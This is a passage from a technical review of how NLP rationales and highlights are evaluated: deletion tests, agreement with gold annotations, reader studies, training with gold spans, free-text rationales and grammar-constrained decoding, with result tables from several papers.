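$$x' = x \odot e, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

The probability $q$ of keeping an entry is $s$ for sufficiency and $1-s$ for comprehensiveness. If "superb" has a score of 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps about 90% of the entries in its vector and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 10%. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses these versions alongside the ordinary ones because deleting whole words may produce unfamiliar inputs. A vector with half its entries set to zero is also unfamiliar, so these versions probably reduce the problem without removing it.

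Another repair measures each score against an empty text, as *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) does. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 on the full review, 0.70 on the span alone and 0.60 on no text at all. The raw sufficiency score is the drop from 0.80 to 0.70. A drop of only 0.10 looks good, but the span has recovered only half of the 0.20 that the full text added. Comparing with the empty text corrects for a model that leans towards one label whatever the input. The fragments are still unnatural inputs, though, and the empty text is an even stranger one.

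Retraining models on shortened texts addresses the cause. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5 to 50 per cent of the words. The models then handled shortened inputs much better and lost an average of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy across six datasets. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on random subsets of words, which removed the repeated "the" without hurting its predictions on complete texts.

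This is the most convincing repair, and it lowers accuracy only slightly. But the scores describe the retrained model, so they are evidence about a deployed system only if the developer deploys that version. Someone who studies a finished model from outside cannot use the method. It also does not solve the problem of duplicate evidence, and Kamp and colleagues found in 2025 that sufficiency also varies with the context around the span. Tests that replace the evidence with other fluent text avoid fragments.

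### Overlap with gold rationales and reader studies

Researchers measure plausibility either by comparing a highlight with the gold rationale or by showing it to people. ERASER has two main overlap scores for fixed highlights. Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted words that are gold, with recall, the share of gold words that the model highlighted. The other score compares whole spans. It divides the number of words two spans share by the number they cover together, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5.

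In the film review, the scattered highlight "thin", "but", "acting" and "superb" has a precision and recall of 0.5, so its token F1 is also 0.5. It has no matching span because "acting" and "superb" each cover only a quarter of the gold span. The highlight "acting is superb" covers three of the gold span's four words, so it matches, and its token F1 is 0.86.

The gold rationales are uncertain. DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.62 on a set of yes/no questions to 0.85 on a set of factual claims. The original annotators of the film reviews did not always mark all the evidence, so a model can lose points for highlighting good evidence they left out. The benchmark includes more complete annotations for part of the test data.

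Reader studies don't require an exact match. Jain and colleagues replaced FRESH's predictor with human readers to test whether people could classify a text from the highlight alone. They used film reviews and MultiRC, a dataset for judging whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. For each method, they took highlights from 100 test texts and showed each highlight to three paid online workers. The workers chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and rated how easy the highlight was to read from 1 to 5. The researchers took the majority label and averaged the ratings.

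| Source of the highlight | Film reviews: correct labels | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: correct labels | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| Random, one passage | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, one passage | 0.88 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered words | 0.84 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.19 |
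| FRESH, one passage | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's highlights are "reasonably plausible" and that readers strongly prefer continuous passages. The preference is well supported, but the claim of plausibility needs to be checked against the results for random passages. On MultiRC, readers chose the correct label 69% of the time with FRESH's passages and 65% with random ones. That gap is smaller than the standard error of about 5 percentage points expected with 100 texts. The result for film reviews is better, although readers could already label 84% of them correctly from a random passage.

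Readers' confidence was a poor guide to how useful a highlight was. On MultiRC, readers were more confident with passages from Lei and colleagues' method than with those from FRESH (an average of 2.90 against 2.78), but they chose the right label less often (0.57 against 0.69). Their task was to choose the correct label, so the study did not measure whether they could predict the model's answer.

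### Asking the model for its own highlights

Users of a chat model can ask it which words mattered to its answer. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared these prompted rationales with attribution methods, which compute each word's importance from attention weights or gradients. They used three datasets: e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), FEVER (whether a text supports or refutes a claim) and MedicalBios (the medical occupation described in a short biography). They tested five models, all long since replaced by newer ones: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

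The first version of the paper covered only e-SNLI and MedicalBios, and reported that prompted rationales agreed better with human rationales than attribution methods did. The revision added FEVER and concluded instead that attribution methods generally agree better, especially after fine-tuning. Because this finding reversed between versions, it is weak support for either side. Both versions found attribution methods more faithful.

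To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the highlighted words and counted how often the model's label changed. This test did not work for some models before fine-tuning. On e-SNLI, the three open models had accuracies between 31% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the examples. Masking every word in the input changed none of the answers from Mistral or Llama-2, so no rationale for those answers could have scored well, whether or not it was faithful.

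After fine-tuning, the models classified e-SNLI much better and the test could distinguish between methods. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted rationale | 16.33 | 33.00 | 22.33 |
| Gradient-based rationale (input × gradient) | 41.33 | 46.00 | 46.00 |
| Random words | 27.00 | 26.67 | 28.33 |
| Gold rationale | 50.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
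| All words | 68.67 | 57.33 | 81.33 |

The gradient-based method beat prompting for all three models on all three datasets, though some margins were small. On MedicalBios, which has only about 100 annotated texts, the gap for Llama-2 was 2.65 points, or about three texts. In two of the three e-SNLI columns, prompted rationales did worse than random words. This may be partly because the models sometimes failed to follow instructions, listing too few words or words that were not in the text, which left less to mask.

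In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, masking the gold rationale changed the answer at least as often as masking the words chosen by the best attribution method. As far as masking can show, then, these fine-tuned models depended on the words people mark. But on MedicalBios, where the models were already accurate, further fine-tuning lowered the scores of every kind of rationale. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned additional cues and could answer from the words that remained. This is the duplicate-evidence problem again, so scores from different models are not directly comparable.

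Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, which date from 2024. Each model had to edit a text just enough to change its own answer. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and more of their edits fell on evidence that people had marked. When the prompt first asked for the key rationale, the edits were more plausible, in that they agreed better with human marks, but less faithful, in that they changed the model's answer less often.

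The study does not compare prompted rationales with attribution methods, so it does not show whether the rationales still perform worse. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still treats attribution as the better starting point and builds its training examples from the word that an attribution method ranks as most influential.

### When agreement with people is evidence of good reasoning

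*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between agreement with gold rationales and accuracy for models that learn a task from a few examples. This correlation does not establish that the models reason well, because a more capable model may be better at both classifying texts and finding the evidence people would mark, even if its answers do not depend on that evidence.

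In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) argue that a model explanation's agreement with a human one is evidence of right reasoning only if the explanation is also faithful, meaning that it describes what the model used. They tested this on models that answer questions about computer-generated images, where the rationale is a set of image regions. Across the models, average agreement with human importance scores correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19).

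They then sorted about 4 million predictions into three groups by the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of their explanations. In the most faithful group, the chance that an answer was correct rose from about 12.5% when the explanation agreed least with people to about 90% when it agreed most. In the least faithful group, agreement was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

The training results support the same conclusion. VisFIS adds four losses based on human marks, one of which rewards agreement. The full method raised accuracy from 71.37% to 72.82% on ordinary test questions and from 36.80% to 43.78% on questions with a different mix of answers. But its average agreement score was 22.67, below the 28.82 of a model trained without human marks, so higher overall agreement cannot explain the gain in accuracy.

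These numbers may not carry over from images to text. Ying and colleagues note that the relationships they found are not necessarily causal. Their faithfulness groups depend on deletion scores, so unfamiliar inputs may have put some predictions in the wrong group.

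## Experiments on span supervision and accuracy

Developers who add gold spans to training usually hope to improve the model's accuracy as well as its highlights. A film-review classifier trained to rely on phrases like "the acting is superb" might make fewer mistakes, especially on texts from a new field, where shortcuts learned from the training data stop working. So far the gains in accuracy have mostly been small, and they vary with the model and the task.

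### Four small models on six datasets

Kamp and colleagues tested attention regularisation on six datasets. The percentages show how much of each text belongs to the rationale on average:

- **AURC-8 (41%)**: whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. In one version the test sentences cover the same topics as the training data, and in the other they cover new topics.
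- **SST (46%)**: whether a snippet of a film review is positive or negative.
- **HateXplain (19%)**: whether a post is normal, offensive or hateful. In the "union" version the rationale is every word that any annotator marked, and in the "intersection" version only the words that all of them marked.
- **e-SNLI (21%)**: how two sentences are logically related.
- **CoNLL-chunk (1%)**: whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase, which is then the rationale.
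- **CoNLL-NER (7%)**: whether a sentence contains a certain type of name.

Counting the different versions, there are 14 tasks. The four models have between 110 and 160 million parameters. In BERT and ModernBERT, each position can attend to the whole text, while in Pythia and GPT-Neo it can attend only to earlier words. Kamp and colleagues trained every combination of model and task three times, with different random seeds.

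They summarise the results in two ratios:

$$TC = \frac{\text{F1 of a classifier trained to mark rationale tokens}}{\text{F1 of giving every token the more common label}}$$

$$AR = \frac{\text{F1 on the task with attention regularisation}}{\text{F1 on the task without it}}$$

TC measures how well a model can learn to recognise the words that people marked. AR measures whether training on those words improves the model's answers to plain text, so an AR of 1.14 is an improvement of 14%. Each cell gives TC, then AR:

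| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, same topics | 1.43 / 1.01 | 1.53 / 0.93 | 1.66 / 1.01 | 1.58 / 0.99 |
| Arguments, new topics | 1.57 / 1.14 | 1.62 / 0.93 | 1.86 / 0.97 | 1.74 / 0.97 |
| Film reviews | 1.60 / 1.00 | 1.65 / 1.00 | 1.73 / 1.03 | 1.61 / 1.00 |
| Hate speech, union | 1.15 / 1.01 | 1.13 / 1.07 | 1.20 / 1.22 | 1.18 / 1.02 |
| Hate speech, intersection | 1.04 / 0.99 | 1.05 / 1.03 | 1.06 / 1.14 | 1.05 / 1.02 |
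| e-SNLI | 1.21 / 1.00 | 1.09 / 1.00 | 1.23 / 0.98 | 1.09 / 0.99 |
| Adverb phrase | 1.01 / 1.00 | 1.01 / 0.98 | 1.02 / 0.95 | 1.01 / 1.02 |
| Adjective phrase | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.01 / 1.01 | 1.01 / 1.05 | 1.01 / 0.99 |
| Subordinate clause | 1.01 / 1.01 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.01 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Particle | 1.00 / 1.03 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Person | 1.09 / 1.01 | 1.12 / 1.01 | 1.14 / 1.01 | 1.11 / 1.00 |
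| Organisation | 0.90 / 0.99 | 1.07 / 1.01 | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.07 / 1.00 |
| Location | 0.94 / 1.00 | 1.05 / 1.00 | 1.07 / 1.02 | 1.04 / 1.03 |
| Other names | 1.01 / 1.00 | 1.02 / 1.03 | 1.02 / 0.98 | 1.01 / 1.03 |

Attention regularisation raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations. To see which gains were consistent, Kamp and colleagues resampled the three runs and computed 95% intervals for AR. The whole interval was above 1 for ten of the 27 gains: five with BERT, three with Pythia, two with ModernBERT and none with GPT-Neo. In six other combinations the whole interval was below 1, so the extra loss consistently lowered the score there. Kamp and colleagues warn that intervals from three runs are rough.

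Span supervision had its best result with BERT on new topics, where F1 rose from 0.692 to about 0.79. This cut the gap between new and familiar topics from about 0.12 to 0.03. The other three models did slightly worse on new topics after the same training, so the experiments give only weak support to the idea that gold spans help models generalise.

ModernBERT has the highest AR in the table, 1.22 on hate speech, but its F1 without regularisation was only 0.499. Regularisation raised it to about 0.61, still below plain BERT's 0.66. The baseline was also unstable. The union and intersection versions of the dataset have the same labels and differ only in their rationales, which plain ModernBERT never uses, so it should score about the same on both. It scored 0.499 on one and 0.547 on the other, a ratio of 1.10 with no change of method.

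This also affects Kamp and colleagues' suggestion that developers keep every word that any annotator marked. They based this on AR being mostly higher with the union of the annotations than with the intersection. That advantage disappears when the ratios are converted back into scores, because the union's higher ratios came from lower baselines. BERT and GPT-Neo score almost the same with either version, while Pythia and ModernBERT score slightly higher with the intersection (about 0.64 against 0.62, and 0.62 against 0.61).

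TC has a similar weakness. When only 1% of the words belong to the rationale, labelling every word "not rationale" gives an F1 of up to 0.997, and no classifier could achieve a TC above 1.003. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score the classifier closes, and Kamp and colleagues use it when they compute correlations. By that measure BERT does better on e-SNLI (49%) than on arguments with familiar topics (37%), although its TC is higher on the arguments (1.43 against 1.21).

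### Whether sufficiency predicts useful spans

If sufficiency could identify useful spans in advance, developers would know which annotations to pay for. A sufficiency near zero means that the gold span is enough for the answer by itself. Kamp and colleagues expected such spans to be easy to recognise and helpful in training. Across the six datasets, they found no correlation between sufficiency and TC. The correlation with AR was −0.49 for BERT, in the expected direction, but with six data points it could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other models, the correlation with AR was weak or absent.

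They then looked at individual texts, and the pattern contradicted their expectation. On arguments about new topics, the regularised BERT model was right on 95% of the texts in the top tenth for sufficiency, where the gold span alone was not enough, and on 33% of those in the bottom tenth. On hate speech with the intersection rationales, where the extra loss had not helped, the figures were 69% and 54%. For all four models, the gap between the top and bottom tenths was larger on the task where regularisation had helped most than on the one where it had helped least.

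Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the surrounding words, and they propose calling it "contextual impact". The film review is consistent with this. Its sufficiency was slightly negative because of the remark about the plot, which is outside the span, so we can infer little from the score about how good the span is as evidence.

Part of this pattern, however, follows from how Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency. They use the probability of the correct label, so a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gave that label a probability above 0.5 on the full text. In a task with two labels, this means the model was right. A score below −0.5 means that the probability on the full text was under 0.5, so the model was wrong. Kamp and colleagues point to thresholds at exactly these values in the argument task, but the unregularised model's results would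 have the same thresholds whatever words the annotators had marked. The regularised model usually gives similar answers and probably inherits much of the pattern. This leaves the negative finding that sufficiency is a poor basis for deciding which spans to train on.

### UNIREX and REFER

UNIREX and REFER add losses for faithfulness as well as for agreement with gold rationales. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini compare both with earlier methods on e-SNLI, taking the scores for the other methods from Chan and colleagues. All the highlights in this table except those in the first and last rows come from systems trained on gold rationales:

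| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Overlap with gold (token F1) | Task score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, gradient-based highlights | 0.308 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 90.8 |
| FRESH with gold spans | 0.143 | 0.000 | 0.776 | 73.4 |
| UNIREX, plausibility loss only | 0.311 | 0.371 | 0.776 | 90.8 |
| UNIREX, all losses | 0.335 | 0.346 | 0.775 | 90.5 |
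| REFER, plausibility loss only | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.791 | 87.8 |
| REFER, all losses | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.813 | 91.1 |
| REFER, faithfulness losses only | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.444 | 90.7 |

(The UNIREX rows are for the version with two separate networks.)

With the plausibility loss alone, UNIREX doubled the overlap with gold rationales while comprehensiveness hardly changed. This is expected, since that loss trains only the extractor. On SST, the ordinary model had an accuracy of 93.8% and this version of UNIREX had 94.9%, although the difference in their training should not affect the answer. This gap gives a measure of noise, so a difference of about one point between methods on these tests means little.

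Hiding most of the text from the answering network lowers scores by far more than that noise. FRESH's task score on e-SNLI was 17 points below the ordinary model's. On CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, its accuracy was 20.4%, compared with the ordinary model's 63.6%. UNIREX and REFER, which give the answering network the full text, reached 62.5% and 64.2% on CoS-E when trained with all their losses.

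Both papers rank methods by a composite score. Chan and colleagues rescale each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. On five datasets, the best version of UNIREX beat earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on this scale. Lost accuracy lowers the score less when the comparison includes a very weak method. On CoS-E, accuracies range from 20.4% to 64.6%, so a loss of two percentage points lowers the task component by only 0.045. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini claim an advantage for REFER on both of their datasets, but in their CoS-E table the best version of UNIREX scores 0.813 and REFER with all its losses scores 0.808.

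Tests on unfamiliar data are more revealing about accuracy. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained REFER on e-SNLI with and without the extra losses, then tested it on other sets of sentence pairs:

| Test set | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Sufficiency without | Sufficiency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.47 | 90.33 | 0.205 | 0.059 |
| MNLI (more varied sources) | 74.65 | 74.10 | 0.206 | 0.109 |
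| HANS (pairs built to catch shortcuts) | 67.09 | 66.06 | 0.305 | 0.071 |
| MNLI, edited so that the label changes | 82.66 | 82.11 | 0.226 | 0.091 |
| MNLI, edited so that it stays the same | 88.72 | 88.37 | 0.201 | 0.050 |

Accuracy fell slightly on all five sets. It rose only on a sixth, from 76% to 78%, but that set has 50 texts, so the difference is one answer. HANS matters most here because it contains pairs such as "The judges admired the doctors" and "The doctors admired the judges", where a model that relies on shared words will wrongly predict that the second sentence follows from the first. If gold rationales had taught the model better reasons, accuracy should have improved on HANS. The rationales did improve on the deletion tests, but this result is open to doubt because training used the same quantities that those tests measure.

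Chan and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy in transfer. They trained models on the film reviews in SST and tested them on reviews from Yelp and Amazon. When the extractor and the task model shared a transformer, accuracy dropped from 92.5% to 86.6% on Yelp and from 91.1% to 81.8% on Amazon, though the Amazon figure varied a lot between runs. Testing only on SST would not have revealed these losses, because accuracy there barely changed (93.8% to 93.7%). With two separate networks, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on Yelp and 1.8 points on Amazon.

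A model needs few annotated texts to produce more plausible highlights. REFER's highlights overlapped with gold rationales nearly as much when half of the training texts had them as when all did. On SST, UNIREX scored about 0.75 for agreement with the annotators when 0.5% of the texts had gold rationales, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 when all did. But for REFER, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also report that task performance declined as they annotated more texts, and that faithfulness had no clear relation to the number of annotations.

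### Court cases with imperfect annotations

Gold rationales are expensive, so developers sometimes use a cheaper substitute. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model reads the facts of a case one paragraph at a time and predicts which of 40 articles of the European Convention the applicant claims were violated. It also selects about 30% of the paragraphs as its rationale.

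For training, they collected "silver" rationales automatically from phrases such as "See paragraphs 2 and 4" in the court's decisions. A legal expert marked gold rationales for 50 test cases. The silver rationales were incomplete and included paragraphs that the judges had cited only for technical reasons.

The alternative was a loss that needs no annotations, which Chalkidis and colleagues call singularity. At each step, training draws a random selection of paragraphs of the permitted size and penalises the model if its own selection doesn't give better predictions. The penalty is smaller when the two selections overlap heavily, since there is then little to choose between them. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column scores how highly each model ranks the paragraphs in the gold rationales:

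| Training | Task F1, selected paragraphs only | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Match with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on length only | 69.5 | 0.063 | 0.181 | 51.9 ± 5.7 |
| Limit and singularity | 70.5 | 0.040 | 0.204 | 53.6 ± 2.3 |
| Silver rationales | 69.2 | 0.053 | 0.191 | 51.4 ± 6.7 |

An otherwise similar model without any selection had an F1 of 73.7, and random paragraphs scored 35.1 for agreement with the expert. Singularity did best on every measure, but its lead over silver rationales in agreement with the expert is well within the variation between runs. A safer conclusion is that silver rationales gave no visible advantage over a simple limit on length. Silver rationales are noisy annotations, so this result doesn't show how careful ones would have done.

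Even the best selections differed greatly from the expert's. The models often picked references to medical examinations as support for a claim of torture, without any concrete evidence of torture. The unselected paragraphs could still have had an influence, because two transformer layers mix information between paragraphs before the selection.

### Written rationales in a larger model

All of these models are small, and their rationales are words or paragraphs selected from the input. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested free-text rationales with LLaMA-2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that newer models have since overtaken. On 18 datasets, they trained one copy to give only the answer and another to write a rationale first. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales for 20,000 training examples per dataset, and they kept only those that led to the correct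 answer.

Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets, but it rose on two sets of science questions and by more than 40 points on the four sets of mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with other models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, rationales from other writers, and different prompts. Rationales still lowered accuracy on some of the tasks.

They explain the difference by the difficulty of the task. One of their measures of difficulty is the accuracy of the copy that gives only answers, and they fit a straight line to predict the gain from it. The formula in the paper has a plus sign where the reported trend requires a minus. Corrected, it is:

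$$\text{change in accuracy} = 0.673 - 0.803 \times \text{accuracy with answers only}$$

The predicted change is zero at an accuracy of 84%. A classifier that already gets 90% of film reviews right would lose about 5 points by learning to write rationales. This is a rough guide, partly because a model at 90% can gain at most 10 points. Another measure, the length of the rationales that LLaMA-2 writes by itself, gave a similar trend, but the length of GPT-3.5's rationales did not.

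Zhu and colleagues also tested calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sampled ten answers to each question, took the most common one and used its share of the ten as the confidence. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped answers of similar confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Training on answers alone had made the model badly overconfident on some tasks. On the five tasks where rationales helped most, the error was 0.51 after training on answers alone, 0.06 after training with rationales, and 0.12 for the untrained model answering directly. Calibration was better with rationales on 12 of the 18 datasets.

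A transformer's flexibility includes its probability distribution over outputs, which accuracy does not measure. In these experiments, ordinary fine-tuning distorted the model's confidence more than fine-tuning with rationales did. But the gains in calibration had a correlation of 0.97 with the gains in accuracy, and calibration worsened on the tasks where rationales lowered accuracy most.

### Why the results differ

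Task difficulty explains part of the variation among the small models too. On the eight tasks where plain BERT already had an F1 above 0.88, attention regularisation changed the score by at most about 1%. The largest gains came where the starting score was low. A low starting score seems necessary for improvement but not sufficient, since GPT-Neo started between 0.35 and 0.76 on every task and had no consistent gains.

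Annotation density clearly affects TC, mostly because of the baseline, but affects accuracy much less. Film reviews have the densest rationales of the six datasets, and three of the four models gained no accuracy from them. Particles have some of the sparsest, and BERT gained 3%.

The gains from attention regularisation varied by model. BERT had the most consistent gains, but ModernBERT had fewer than Pythia, which can attend only to earlier words. These results do not fit well with Kamp and colleagues' expectation that the method would suit BERT and ModernBERT better because each position in those models can attend to the whole text.

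The experiments differ most clearly in whether the loss is applied to attention or to text. Attention regularisation changes the weights but not the amount of computation the model uses to answer. A model that writes a rationale before answering runs the whole network again for each new token and can use what it has already written. In a problem with several arithmetic steps, for example, it can write down one result and work from it. This probably explains why rationales add 40 points in mathematics, while in the experiments on attention a gain of even 10% was rare. It may also explain why rationales can hurt on easy tasks, where the model has little need of intermediate results and the extra text adds chances for error.

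Earlier results with marked words were just as mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite gains of 0.4% to 3% in one set of experiments and no reliable gain on unfamiliar data in another. They suggest two reasons gold spans might not help. The model may already rely on similar words, so the spans add nothing, or the spans may draw it away from shortcuts that had raised its score on ordinary test data. If the second reason is right, a model should do better on new data even if it does no better on familiar data. BERT's results on arguments fit that prediction, but REFER's results on HANS count against it.

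### What accuracy says about faithfulness

Chan and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how little accuracy reveals about the evidence a model uses. They trained UNIREX's task model on SST with the two faithfulness losses, which push it to depend on a given set of words, and varied the words. The deletion scores are for the words used in each row:

| Words the model learned to depend on | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
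|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94.1 | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Gold rationale | 93.8 | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words the annotators had not marked | 93.5 | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Words chosen by a gradient-based method | 93.0 | 0.292 | 0.171 |

The four accuracies are within about a point of each other, so accuracy alone does not distinguish the model that learned to use the right evidence from the one that learned to use everything else. Comprehensiveness was slightly higher for the unmarked words than for the gold rationale.

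BERT's gain in accuracy on new topics is also ambiguous. The model may have begun to rely on the marked words, or the extra loss may simply have prevented it from overfitting to the training topics. Training on random spans of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Kamp and colleagues report no such control. They did check whether gold spans became more sufficient after attention regularisation, as they should if the models had learned to rely on them. In BERT and Pythia, sufficiency instead moved further from zero, varied more, or both.

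A large accuracy gain is more informative with free-text rationales. If a model solves many more mathematics problems when it writes its steps first, the writing must be contributing to the answers. However, the gain does not show that any particular sentence was a real reason for an answer, and if accuracy stays the same or falls, even this indirect evidence is missing.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how highlights differ between correct and wrong answers. In REFER, the overlap between highlights and gold rationales was 0.80 for correct answers and 0.70 for wrong ones, but sufficiency worsened from 0.049 to 0.157. When the model was wrong, its highlights still looked much like the annotators' choices but supported its answer less well.

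Chan and colleagues found that highlights can mislead readers about a system's answers. Five people saw 50 film reviews with highlights from different systems and guessed whether each system had called the review positive or negative. They were right 83.6% of the time with UNIREX's highlights but only 41.2% of the time, below chance, with those of A2R, a select-then-predict method that had also learned from gold rationales. A2R's highlights resembled the gold rationales, but its answers were often wrong, so readers inferred the correct label when the system had given the other one. Of the four trained systems in the study, A2R's highlights made readers most confident.

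## How decoding is constrained to rules and what can be proved about it

Constrained decoding needs no training. Each time the model is about to pick a token, a separate program removes the illegal ones. That program follows exact rules, so researchers can prove some of its effects instead of only measuring them.

### Masking one token at a time

The rule has to be one that a program can check on unfinished text. In the usual arrangement, which *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. Producing each token takes five steps:

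1. The parser updates its state, which records how far through the rule the text has got.
2. It lists the legal tokens, meaning those after which the text can still end legally.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the mask. It hides possible outputs, whereas the masks in select-then-predict hide words of the input.
4. The decoder divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, $Z$, so that they add up to 1 again.
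5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The rule is often a grammar, which is a set of instructions for building up a text from parts. This small grammar makes the model label the film review and then quote from it (the vertical bar means "or"):

- answer → label : quotation
- label → positive | negative
- quotation → the acting is superb | the plot is thin

Suppose that each word is one token, and so is the colon. The probabilities here are invented:

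| Text so far | Legal next tokens | Model's own probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | positive, negative | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| positive | : | 0.60 | 1 |
| positive: | the | 0.70 | 1 |
| positive: the | acting, plot | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| positive: the acting | is | 0.90 | 1 |
| positive: the acting is | superb | 0.50 | 1 |
| positive: the acting is superb | (end of text) | 0.80 | 1 |

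At the first step, the model gives 0.60 of its probability to words such as "The", which would begin an ordinary sentence. The mask removes them, so $Z$ is 0.40. The grammar allows more than one option at only two of the seven steps. After "acting", it determines the rest of the quotation.

Real grammars can refer to themselves. In JSON, a format programs use to exchange labelled fields, an object can contain another object, so the parser has to track which brackets are still open. Tokens also rarely match the grammar's words. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that a token may cover only part of a word in the grammar, which leaves the parser's state unchanged even though fewer continuations are now allowed.

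Checking the whole vocabulary at every step is slow. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) computes masks in advance for whole classes of parser states and reports speeds close to those of unconstrained decoding. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) generate code by drawing a token, checking it, and drawing another if it fails. This gives each legal token the same probability as masking and rescaling would.

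### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, divide rules into three types according to what they restrict.

**Format constraints** fix the shape of the output, for instance a JSON object with one field called "answer" that may hold any text.

Validity constraints also limit which answers are allowed. For example, the answers in one mathematics competition are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a rule can exclude any other answer even if no one knows the solution.

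**Reasoning constraints** apply to the text the model writes before its answer. A simple one makes the model begin with "Let's think step by step", and stricter ones allow only certain kinds of step.

A validity constraint can correct an answer as well as its format. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a model was asked to join the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca". It correctly listed the letters as o, y, a, a, but then answered "oya". Under a rule requiring exactly four letters, the same model answered "oyaa". The rule contained no information about these names. It excluded the three-letter answer, and the best continuation it allowed happened to be correct.

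### How masking distorts the model's preferences

A mask can check whether a legal ending exists, but it doesn't account for how likely the model was to reach one. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and each has only one legal ending. Without the mask, the model would reach that ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

| Output | Free sampling | Masking | Model's distribution restricted to legal outputs |
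|---|---|---|---|
| A, legal ending | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.143 |
| B, legal ending | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.857 |
| Anything illegal | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Both A and B can lead to a legal output, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, then forces the legal ending in either case. The last column instead shows the model's own probabilities for the two legal outputs, each divided by their total, 0.42.

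If "B, legal ending" is the correct answer, masking raises its probability from 0.36 to 0.40. But masking still distorts the relative probabilities of the legal outputs, because B's was six times as likely as A's before masking, and A's is more likely afterward.

Masking divides the probability of each legal output by the product of the $Z$ values along its path. That product is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so A's output becomes 10 times as likely and B's 1.11 times as likely. The outputs that gain most are those where the model had put the most probability on rule-breaking tokens along the way. If the whole answer is a single token, all legal outputs are divided by the same $Z$, so their relative probabilities don't change. For example, removing "mixed" from the labels for the film review leaves the ratio of "positive" to "negative" unchanged.

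Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrate the effect on Mixtral, an open model. They prompted it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that accepts any five-digit string starting with 1, but only one string starting with 0, namely 00000. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, and the grammar then forced it to output 00000, which violates the instruction. Some strings that started with 1 must also have ended in 0, probably because the model had no information that the fifth digit would be the last.

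### Two ways to correct the distortion

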